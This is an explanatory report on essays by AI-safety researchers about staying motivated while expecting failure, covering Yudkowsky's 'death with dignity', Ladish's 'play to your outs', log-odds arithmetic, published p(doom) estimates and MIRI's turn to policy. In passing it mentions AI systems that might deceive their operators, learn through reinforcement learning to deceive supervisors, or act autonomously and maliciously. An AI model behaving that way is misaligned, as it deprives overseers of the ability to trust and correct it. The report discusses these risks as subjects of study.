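# Working on AI risk while expecting failure: dignity, acceptance and "playing to your outs"

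## What problem do these essays try to solve?

Some people who work on AI safety expect the work to fail. Since 2015, several of them have written essays on how to keep going anyway. The essays discuss what to aim for when success looks out of reach, how to feel about the odds, and what to do with an ordinary working day. The best-known ones made "death with dignity" and "playing to your outs" common phrases in the field. Most of the essays are short, informal pieces written for colleagues.

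The essays concern work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that this is difficult because engineers create a large language model by letting a training process adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation. Pessimists fear a future system that plans far better than any human, has picked up goals its makers never intended, and has little reason to keep people alive. Kraus argues that their case is unproven because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win a conflict with humanity, or how the world will change before such a system exists. The essays mostly assume a bleak answer and address how to work and live with it.

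People who work on AI risk use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Most of the essays appeared on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who care about reasoning well, especially with probabilities. Some discussion also happens on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The readerships overlap, and writers often post the same piece on both. Contributors include researchers at AI companies and nonprofits, students and programmers. The most important organisation for this report is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI (2024) gives its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI.

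### Why low odds are a practical problem

A researcher might put humanity's chance of survival at half a percent. If their work doubled that chance, which is a generous assumption, it would save roughly 40 million of the 8.3 billion people alive in expectation, counting each life in proportion to the chance of saving it. Hardly any other career would save nearly as many. The difficulty is that the researcher would still expect everyone to die. As Yudkowsky put it, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%".

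The zeros in that line are rounded. If the chance of success really were zero and nothing could raise it, as a fatalist believes, effort would be pointless and no essay could change that. Someone who thinks success is only very unlikely still has a reason to work, but may not feel motivated to.

A short LessWrong post, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, describes how people tend to react when they care a great deal about humanity's survival but see nothing they can do that has a decent chance of securing it. The sensible response is to pick whatever has the best chance, however small, but people often do nothing. They leave alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or they spend a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. The post presents this as an unfortunate fact of human psychology and cites no study for it.

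*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), which introduced the rival slogan, drew a long reply from a commenter who described two ways to go wrong besides giving up. The first is self-deception. People who cannot bear the odds stop looking at the hard part of the problem and drift towards plans that feel vaguely good, often by assuming that they live in a world where their plan would work. The commenter thought a person might get away with such an assumption about once, but that after a couple of times "you're just living in a fantasy world". For example, if a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than one in a hundred.

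The commenter also worried that people facing doom would rashly turn to extreme schemes that use up the trust different groups need to cooperate, and that would not solve the problem even if carried out successfully. Another commenter on the same essay explained how a careful person could come to favor such a scheme. A drastic plan can look rational to anyone who assumes there is no other way to avoid losing everything. People can make that assumption without noticing, just by never asking whether somebody else has, or will have, a better idea.

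Telling a discouraged researcher that things may turn out fine helps keep them from giving up but invites self-deception, while insisting on the low odds of survival guards against self-deception but makes giving up more tempting. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three possible ways out of this dilemma. People can change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them as they should. That would be ideal, but hardly anyone manages it. They can change their beliefs and become convinced that something they do makes survival likely. Or they can change their goal to one they can make progress on, as Yudkowsky did in 2022. The last two are risky because the best action under the new belief or goal may differ from the best action under the old one. The post rates a false belief as more dangerous because beliefs are connected, so people who talk themselves into optimism about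 survival will start making poor predictions about AI in general.

### How far the estimates differ

In September 2026 these private numbers became headline news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public post warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then put the chance above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul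 Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no percentage, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates from better-known figures. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave an estimate with an unusually short time horizon, which *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes at length. The table lists these estimates together.

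| Who | Estimate | Of what | Within | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | not stated | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 99.5% | a particular journalist dying at the hands of AI | not stated | Kraus |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | p(doom) | not stated | Scribner |
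| Buck Shlegeris | maybe 20% | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | one year | Wennerberg |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | p(doom) | not stated | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Wennerberg |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | not stated | The Jerusalem Post |
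| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | not stated | Scribner |

The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. A major war that AI sets off next year, but that most people survive, would count towards Shlegeris's 20% but not Hubinger's 10%. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But different definitions can't explain the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun, who disagree about the risk itself.

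No one has a method for settling it, either. Hinton told CNN in August that people who give such numbers, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) writes that the figure looks like something people make up to avoid thinking through a complicated question. Even if he is right, the essays' problem remains, because a belief can drain a person just as much when it is badly founded.

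Taken literally, the futility argument applies to Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and few others in the table. A researcher who puts p(doom) at 99.5% has to explain to themselves why they bother. One who puts it at 10 or 20% has to manage fear, but thinks survival is likely and can easily see the point of the work. Still, someone with a p(doom) of 15% can be quite sure that their own project will make no difference, and they then face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

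Ordinary Americans also have gloomy expectations. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 how likely various predictions about AI were to come true at some point in the future. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely, or 53% altogether after rounding. The other 47% thought it unlikely, but the item had no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to take a side. Some answers also conflict. In the same list, 63% thought it likely that AI will grow too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have called both likely. Wording matters too. When a different YouGov survey asked whether people were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 41% were (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).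 The 53% is better read as a sign of widespread unease than as a forecast of the kind researchers argue over.

People have had many reasons for that unease. In September 2026 Scribner cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Wennerberg reports that in November the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicted that an AI able to match an employee of an AI lab would arrive in 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". The question of how to respond to such forecasts, once discussed by a few thousand forum readers, now has an audience of millions.

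### The essays, 2015 to 2026

The earliest of the main texts dates from 2015, when Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote about the "grim-o-meter", his name for the inner gauge that sets how grim a person feels. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Ladish responded within days, and by 13 April LessWrong also had a quick guide to confronting doom. Essays on how to be "okay" while expecting doom came in 2023. More essays followed from April 2025, starting with a post that collected and compared the approaches so far. That December Yudkowsky wrote about how he stays sane, and Parv Mahajan wrote about turning 20 in what was probably the run-up to an apocalypse. Those were the two highest-voted posts on LessWrong that month. The older texts have stayed in use, and forum posts were still linking to Ladish's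 essay in August 2026.

### Forecast, mood, motive and plan

Arguments about these essays most often go wrong by confusing forecasts, moods, motives and plans. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and evidence can show that it is too high or too low. A mood is how a person feels from day to day, and it can change after a good night's sleep even if the forecast doesn't. A motive is what gets the person to act, such as duty, love or wanting to win. A plan is what they then do, and it should be judged by its likely effects.

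Wennerberg's essay shows how easily people confuse mood with forecast. He takes safety researchers at their word but cannot understand their tone. He writes that he would be out of his mind if there were a 10 to 50% chance of human extinction next year, yet Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact and Shlegeris buried his estimate in qualifiers. He finds the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates far easier to believe. Tone is weak evidence of what people believe, though, and Wennerberg himself suggests that the researchers may have trained themselves to stay calm because they take the danger seriously. The essayists disagree about whether such training is possible or healthy.

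A forecast does not determine a plan either. Coxon and Hubinger voiced much the same fear in the same week, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Kraus judges that Yudkowsky's pessimism has held steady since 2022, yet MIRI said in a 2024 strategy update that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over the research it had done before. Public opinion is also inconsistent. A year after most respondents in the YouGov survey called the destruction of humanity likely, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

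Ladish considers his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, but he objects to Yudkowsky's frame of mind, which he finds depressing and expects to make him less effective. If he is right that the strategies are the same, the choice between the two slogans depends on how each affects the people who adopt it, which no argument about AI can settle.

The word "hope" causes the most confusion in these essays because writers use it for different things. In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, it means raising the forecast in order to feel able to act, which the post warns against. Ladish uses it to mean a motive. Thinking about the good future he would like to see gets him up in the morning, but he doesn't change his probabilities. "Acceptance" also has more than one meaning. It can mean acknowledging a painful fact without fighting or denying it, which leaves open what to do next. Ladish, however,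 hears "dying with dignity" as a patient's decision to stop fighting, which is already a plan.

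## What did "Death With Dignity" propose?

In his post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He therefore proposed that people stop aiming at survival and instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky supported the forecast by assessing work in the field. He wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment and at least knew it, and that Paul Christiano's plans had no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI lab, destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a new system could be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would then ask what to do about the warning and learn that nobody knew. They would continue the project because the warning might be wrong and rivals were close behind. Even if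 DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI researchers to destroy the world about a year later.

He then asked readers to imagine the same world without Olah, where nobody even tries to look inside the system. Everyone dies in both worlds, but Yudkowsky thought the one with a warning was "a better look on our tombstone". He defended MIRI's failed research on similar grounds, arguing that it would be much sadder to die wondering whether a serious attempt would have worked.

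At first, dignity sounds like honour, but later in the post Yudkowsky defines it as a measure of how likely humanity is to survive. The proposal depends on both meanings, so it works only if whatever would look better on humanity's tombstone also improves the odds of survival. Yudkowsky had explained the previous autumn why he thought it did.

### Where the phrase came from

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous guests in a chat room, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When one guest asked what researchers should work on, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know and saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for an unknown miracle and prepare for it, and that preparing probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline".

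The mainline is the course of events a person thinks most likely. Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a pleasant surprise that shows his picture of the situation is wrong somewhere. Such a surprise would help only people in a position to use it, and he thought the way to get into that position was to do competent work on the world as it appears to be.

When another guest asked what this looked like in practice, Yudkowsky had few concrete suggestions. He said AI labs might agree to keep their research private, or national security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing and running a powerful system's code was as bad as launching a nuclear war. He doubted that either could be done. He also wasn't sure what alignment research to try himself, and he wondered what others were supposed to do. His most definite wish was for a team of trustworthy people who could run large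 machine-learning projects in secret. He thought any world that got an alignment breakthrough would plausibly need such a team to use it, so it made sense to build one before anybody knew what the breakthrough was.

In other MIRI conversations from those months, he used dignity to grade how people running an AI project might behave. In one example, an early system begins to avoid actions that its operators would recognise as bad. He expected the operators to be delighted to have such a good AI. With "unrealistic amounts of dignity", they would see a warning sign, back off and try to align the system, though he thought they would still fail. He also ranked ways of mishandling a safety test. He considered it undignified to train the system on the cases meant to test it, worse to go ahead after it fails the test, and worse still to have no test.

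### Dignity in log odds

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky gave this grading a unit by measuring dignity in bits of log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds in base 2 are log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky called it the logistic success curve. One extra bit takes a probability *p* to 2*p* / (1 + *p*), so the same bit buys very different amounts of survival depending on where humanity starts:

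| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The bit that starts from 50% adds about 167 times as much probability as the one that starts from 0.1%. Across 8.3 billion people, that is roughly 1.4 billion lives in expectation, compared with 8.3 million.

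The unit lets a person stuck in the top row see progress. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* points out that survival is all or nothing, while dignity can take any value, so a researcher who expects humanity to die can still do well on dignity. Ten bits take humanity from 0.1% to about even odds, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough of them would mean nobody had to die. He immediately told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected a handful of projects to add a few bits and further bad news to take more away. He wanted people to attach their feelings to something they could obtain, so he added a personal bonus in which anyone who earns humanity one more dignity point dies with a hundred of their own.

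Christiano liked the unit, though he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording. He wrote in the comments that log odds let people with very different forecasts agree on the value of a piece of work. Suppose he puts the risk of doom at 20%, Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then have a major success on a central problem. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. In bits, these changes are nearly equal, about 1.2 and 1.0, even though Christiano's estimate has halved and Yudkowsky's has barely moved.

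Another commenter compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit gives about 3.3 bits of information whether two or nine dials remain. People can agree on that and still disagree about whether they will ever open the lock.

Christiano also described a model in which the agreement is exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some unknown threshold *T*, and the quality achieved follows a logistic distribution with mean *μ* and spread *s*. The natural log odds of success are then (*μ* − *T*) / *s*. Better research raises *μ*, and each unit of improvement adds 1/*s* to the log odds wherever the threshold lies. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same improvement would add more bits by a pessimist's estimate than by the estimate of someone who thought success and failure equally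 likely.

### What the unit hides

Christiano separated how much a project helps to solve the problem from how doomed humanity is anyway. Bits measure only the first. This makes them useful to researchers comparing AI projects, but not for deciding whether to work on AI at all. Somebody choosing between alignment and, say, pandemic prevention needs to know how many lives each is likely to save, and that depends on the small probabilities that bits leave out.

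Within alignment work, the change of goal does little harm. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the project that adds the most bits also adds the most chance of survival. But averaging bits over uncertain outcomes can favor the wrong project. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project is certain to raise it to 2%, a gain of about one bit. A risky project has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing, for an average gain of about 0.7 bits. The safe project has the higher average gain in bits, but the risky one gives humanity a 5.9% chance of survival, nearly three times as high. Calculating the overall probability first and then converting it to bits avoids this error, and gives the risky project a gain of about 2.6 bits.

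The bit values are guesses. One commenter wrote that he had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the mathematics to be useful, and nobody in the thread produced one. People can use the scale to compare contributions they have already estimated, but it doesn't help them make the estimates.

Yudkowsky used probability, not bits, to decide how hard to work. The post's first question asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he answered, since giving up would hardly improve the odds. He saw no need to stop regretting the loss of the planet. But he also wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. His reason was that effort matters most where the curve is steep. This holds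 for probability but not for bits, because a doubling of the odds is worth the same number of bits at any time. He therefore relied on probability to explain why the work need not consume a person's life, though he had used bits to explain why it is still worth doing near the bottom of the curve.

### Why not bet on a kinder world?

Yudkowsky's second question comes from someone with a clever scheme that is almost certainly doomed. They ask why they shouldn't act as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if the arguments against it are right.

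He called this "stepping sideways out of a mentally uncomfortable world". Like the commenter on Ladish's essay, he thought that a person could safely make such an assumption once at most, and that people who make one go on to make more. A plan might need four things to be true: the first lab to build a dangerous system is a careful one, its rivals are at least two years behind, methods that work on today's models carry over to much stronger ones, and no government seizes the project. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8%. A planner who has stopped counting the assumptions may still feel that the plan is in good shape. The chance is higher if one underlying cause would make all four true, but it cannot exceed 30%.

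A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the trap with a person who sets out early in life to build a time machine because success would be immensely valuable. Evidence builds that they will fail, but the stakes seem too high to stop, so they make increasingly wild plans that all assume time travel is possible. If they settled for inventing flying cars, they could go back to making plans that fit the real world.

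The schemer has a respectable argument from expected value. A plan's expected value is what it achieves if its assumptions hold, multiplied by the chance that they hold, plus what it achieves if they fail, multiplied by the chance that they fail. If everyone dies when the assumptions fail, the second term is zero, so only the world where the assumptions hold deserves attention.

Yudkowsky denied that the second term is zero. He thought that any survivors would be people who had kept working on the situation they actually saw until they turned out to be wrong about part of it in a helpful way. Some made-up numbers show how this could matter more than the scheme. Suppose the four-assumption scheme succeeds half the time when its assumptions hold, for a 0.4% chance of survival. Suppose also that some other lucky break has a 2% chance of happening, and that a well-prepared field could exploit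 half of those breaks. Preparing then gives about a 1% chance of survival, more than twice the scheme's. A scheme that uses up money and goodwill also makes the field less able to exploit a lucky break, and Yudkowsky thought such schemes were usually harmful in this way.

The argument depends on some helpful surprise being much more likely than the particular one a schemer has picked out. With different probabilities, the scheme would be the better choice. The assumption is plausible because an unspecified event can happen in more ways than a specified one, but an unspecified event is also harder to prepare for, as his thin answer in the chat room showed.

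He added that plans in untested fields nearly always do worse than expected. If a plan seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance, and he thought one that seemed 40% likely to work had no real chance. He compared alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security but did not derive these figures. A discount this steep, if applied consistently, would also rule out most serious research.

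The better part of the argument does not depend on the discount. Christiano, who rejected most of the forecast, agreed that saying "if there's a chance it has to be X" very often dooms people from the start. He preferred to fight for each bit as it came. The argument also allows a researcher to spend years on an idea with a 2% chance of working, provided they still believe the chance is 2% and would notice if it fell to zero.

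### How much of it was a joke?

The post ends with a reader asking whether it is all just an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replied "Why, of course!" but then described it as a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. When the reader asked how to decide whether to believe it was a joke, he said to find out what is true and consider nothing else. Just before that, he had said he wanted to give people who might panic "an easy line of retreat". This is an odd ending for a post in which he otherwise defends plain speech and refuses to lie or abandon ethics out of desperation.

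Readers were confused enough that Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He wrote that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because a high p(doom) is not a strategy, and the last answer was a joke because it half pretended that everything before it had been a joke. He added that the pessimism was real and the "0%" was imprecise. Yudkowsky was sincerely recommending that people who shared his pessimism adopt a frame of mind he found motivating, as a guard against self-deception.

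Bensinger then addressed possible readings of the title. He confirmed that the largest group in MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success very unlikely and would run the organisation accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up, that it would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved, or that its researchers had to think in terms of dignity. He also denied that all of them gave humanity less than a 5% chance. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger noted that five people are too few to represent the whole staff, but three of them gave humanity a high enough chance for one bit to increase it substantially. For someone who starts at 30%, one bit adds 16 percentage points.

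The pessimism was not new either. In 2014, the *Financial Times* reported that Soares gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger recalled that Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, whose cooperative spirit impressed him, but later lost that hope as the politics worsened.

One reader answered that confusion was hardly surprising when a post joked about which of its parts were jokes. He also complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think most alignment research outside MIRI would fail too, but hadn't told those researchers what to do instead, and that some of them felt "hung out to dry".

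Bensinger's reply was more useful than the original post on how to prepare for luck. He recommended trying novel approaches to alignment, especially ways to understand the inner workings of current models or to build models that are easier to understand. He also suggested working through major disagreements between researchers and building skilled teams before anyone knew exactly what they would be for. He wrote that people should list the more plausible miracles, decide what evidence would show that one was happening, and plan how to take advantage of it.

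### Could luck be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected to the forecast in *Success without dignity*, writing, "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve." He imagined a future with almost no dignity, where the groups worried about extinction don't grow or gain influence and nobody has a surprising insight. Even then, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

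His story has two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems about as capable as people, and aligning them is fairly easy. A model that has read enormous amounts of human writing may already have a good grasp of what a supervisor wants, so a little further training could be enough to make it act that way. Developers could also train some AIs to critique others, or search hard for situations where a model misbehaves. In the second stage, well-behaved systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help people deal with whatever comes next. They might find a cheap alignment method that works for stronger systems, demonstrate a danger in a way that leads governments to act, or fix so many security holes that dangerous AIs are easier to contain.

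Karnofsky conceded that each stage could fail. AI might become far stronger than its supervisors before they have a safe system to help them, or a few dangerous systems might do fatal damage even when outnumbered. He thought each of these objections was plausible but less than 50% likely. He also noted that the models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and can teach it to deceive its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more, which weakens that part of his case.

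Karnofsky wrote that most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from up close. A flawed effort can still succeed, just as someone sleeping under a bed net full of holes may still avoid malaria. If he is right, the practical advice changes too. People who think only a miracle can save them will try to buy time and find geniuses, whereas Karnofsky thought that ordinary improvements in security, technical standards and public communication all helped. He suspected some researchers of favouring the miracle view because they disliked that kind of work.

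The best reply on LessWrong accepted that doom needs an argument but questioned what counts as luck. The commenter observed that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its effects, citing social media and the food industry. In the commenter's view, humanity has never really controlled technological change, so a good outcome would require it to gain that control for the first time, not just avoid an accident. Expecting this to happen "just by luck" seemed far-fetched to the commenter.

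Soares had earlier given a related reason for putting the risk above 90%. In his view, survival requires many things to go right together: researchers must solve the technical problem in time, the leading organisation must recognise a real solution, and governments must not get in the way. He admitted that these are connected, because a world competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the rest. Listing more obstacles therefore can't push his estimate of the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence.

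That admission limits how low anyone's estimate of humanity's chances can reasonably be. Suppose humanity must clear three hurdles and has a 20% chance at each, which makes its overall chance 0.8%. If there is a 5% chance that this picture is too harsh and the true figure for each hurdle is 90%, the overall chance rises to about 4.4%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the first estimate was wrong. The LessWrong commenter reached a similar conclusion by doubting that any researcher knew enough to be highly confident about how hard alignment is. These replies give good reasons for pessimism, but they don't establish the 0% on which Yudkowsky's post depends. Most people in the field are even further from that figure. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment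 by 2100 was 25%.

### What MIRI did next

In the 2021 chat, a guest asked whether trying to make the public afraid of AI research was hopeless. Yudkowsky did not dismiss the idea outright, but he thought it would probably backfire because officials might conclude that their own country had to build the technology first. Even a two-year delay seemed pointless to him: "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

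MIRI has since made public warning its main work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Its strategy update from that January explains that its 2017 research push had largely failed, that GPT-4 was more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and that the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and a US Senate forum that year opened with the majority leader asking the guests for their p(doom).

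MIRI also had a better answer to the question about delay. Yudkowsky and Soares now wanted humanity to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

This is some evidence for the advice in the 2022 post, but also against its forecast. Yudkowsky had written that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end", but many people did listen. MIRI could take advantage of this unexpected attention partly because it had spent years explaining the danger. It still did not assume that its new plan would work. Its strategy update calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", and MIRI preferred them only because every other plan looked worse.

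In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI (2025) describes as the focus of its efforts that year and which became a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2022 Yudkowsky had told readers that everyone was going to die. The book makes this conditional on somebody building a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and calls the situation "not hopeless" because people can still prevent that. Yudkowsky could have written this without changing his own estimate of the odds much.

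*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In mid-2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a public debate with Soares on the panel, which the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, closed by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Later that year MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

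## What changes if the aim is to "play to your outs"?

Jeffrey Ladish took "playing to your outs", his alternative to "death with dignity", from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which two players draw from their own shuffled decks and try to reduce each other's life total to zero. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, defines an out as a card or situation a player needs to win. It advises players who are far behind to identify their outs and play as if one will turn up.

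Suppose a player has 40 cards left in the deck and will draw two more before the opponent wins. Their only hope is End Hostilities, a card that destroys every creature in play, and the deck still holds two copies. The chance of missing both times is 38/40 × 37/39, or about 90%, so the player has about a 10% chance of drawing one. End Hostilities would destroy the player's own creatures too, so a player who expects to draw it keeps one in hand instead of putting them all into play as a defence, as they normally would. Suppose a player who draws the card wins 30% of the time after playing normally and 70% of the time after holding a creature back. Holding one back then raises the overall chance of winning from about 3% to about 7%. It has no downside if the card doesn't come, because the player loses either way.

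The column also describes a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing badly to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a card that he could use either to kill Ruel's best creature or to damage Ruel directly. Killing the creature would only have delayed defeat by a few turns, although it looked sensible. Jones aimed the card at Ruel, and the next card he drew dealt the last three points of damage.

Some positions have no outs. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* gives the example of a player who needs three more damage cards to win, draws one card a turn and will lose in two turns. No order of cards can save that player, so the right move is to concede.

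### The same strategy under another name

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected only to thinking of this as dying. He compared it to playing Magic, where a good player who is far behind knows they will probably lose but stays careful and alert until the end. He had heard the comparison from Eli Rose while they were discussing Yudkowsky's post with Seraphina Nix. Ladish thought Yudkowsky's warning against getting one's hopes up was unhelpful for most people, and he wanted to keep hope as a motive.

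Ladish warned readers not to take the card-game analogy too literally. Magic players can wait for a particular card because they know what is in their deck. People working on AI may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give them more time. Ladish admitted in the comments that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. A Magic player with no outs should concede, but Ladish had no reason to give up because he couldn't know that there were none.

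Ladish also had to explain how his advice differed from betting on a kinder world, which Yudkowsky had warned against. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it was legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably wouldn't go right in time.

Suppose survival requires both a technical method and a treaty. If the treaty fails, everyone dies whatever the technical researchers did, so they lose nothing by preparing for a world with a treaty. But suppose instead that a researcher's plan works only if the leading lab has no close rivals, while humanity could also survive in other ways. A researcher who assumes there are no close rivals will neglect those other ways. Ladish's defence therefore works for conditions that every successful plan needs, and people have to know which conditions those are.

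### "You do not know all your outs"

The commenter Joe_Collman thought the slogan's main weakness was that people in real life, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. Collman suggested that anyone adopting the slogan should first imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" at them until they had fully absorbed it. Otherwise they might play to the outs they could think of while wrecking others they had never noticed.

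A small change to the End Hostilities example reverses the advice. Preparing for the card sacrificed nothing because normal play was certain to lose without it. Suppose instead that the opponent sometimes blunders, so that normal play wins 5% of the time even if the card never comes, while a player who has weakened their defence to prepare for it still loses in that case. Normal play now wins about 7.5% of games overall, and preparing for the card wins 6.9%. Another commenter made the same point without numbers, arguing that a player whose outs include the next few turns going better than expected will usually do better with moves that are good in general. That commenter concluded that people should drop the phrase "play to your outs" if it really means "learn more about the game".

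Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard but didn't think adding dignity was any easier. He expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people would have found outs and played to them.

Another commenter made what is probably the best case for dignity. Someone comparing two plans may be unable to tell which makes survival more likely, because both look like 0%, but may still be able to tell which is more dignified. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are. On this view, people who know their outs should play to them, and people who don't should do whatever a sane and serious civilisation would do. The method works only if the plans a person finds more dignified also tend to help more. The commenter warned that dignity must not come to mean avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange.

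### Rash plans

Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* briefly addresses the worry that his slogan encourages crazy or violent schemes. He wrote that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", and that playing to your outs is not a licence to carry out bad plans. Several commenters on the essay were not reassured.

One critic pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so "play to your outs" could push nearly all its readers in a good direction and still do harm overall. For example, if a typical good plan adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and a destructive one takes away half a point, the slogan has to inspire more than fifty good plans for every destructive one to do more good than harm. Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought that people drawn to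 rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That example is not very reassuring, since the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

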